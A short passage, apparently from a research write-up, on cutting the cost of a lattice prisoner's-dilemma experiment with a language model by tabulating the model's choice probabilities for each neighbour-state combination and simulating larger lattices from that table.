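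If the prompt reports only the previous round, the experiment may need far fewer answers from the model. Each of an agent's four neighbours then either cooperated or defected and earned one of four possible amounts, which makes eight possibilities per neighbour. Ignoring the order of the neighbours, that gives 330 combinations, or 660 once the agent's own last choice is included. Asking the model 100 times about each would take 66,000 answers per value of T, about as many as two games on the Aragon lattice. An ordinary program could then use the model's choice probabilities to simulate a lattice of any size. The method would fail if the model's answers also depended on the round number or the order in which the prompt lists the neighbours, but a few complete games with the model would reveal that.
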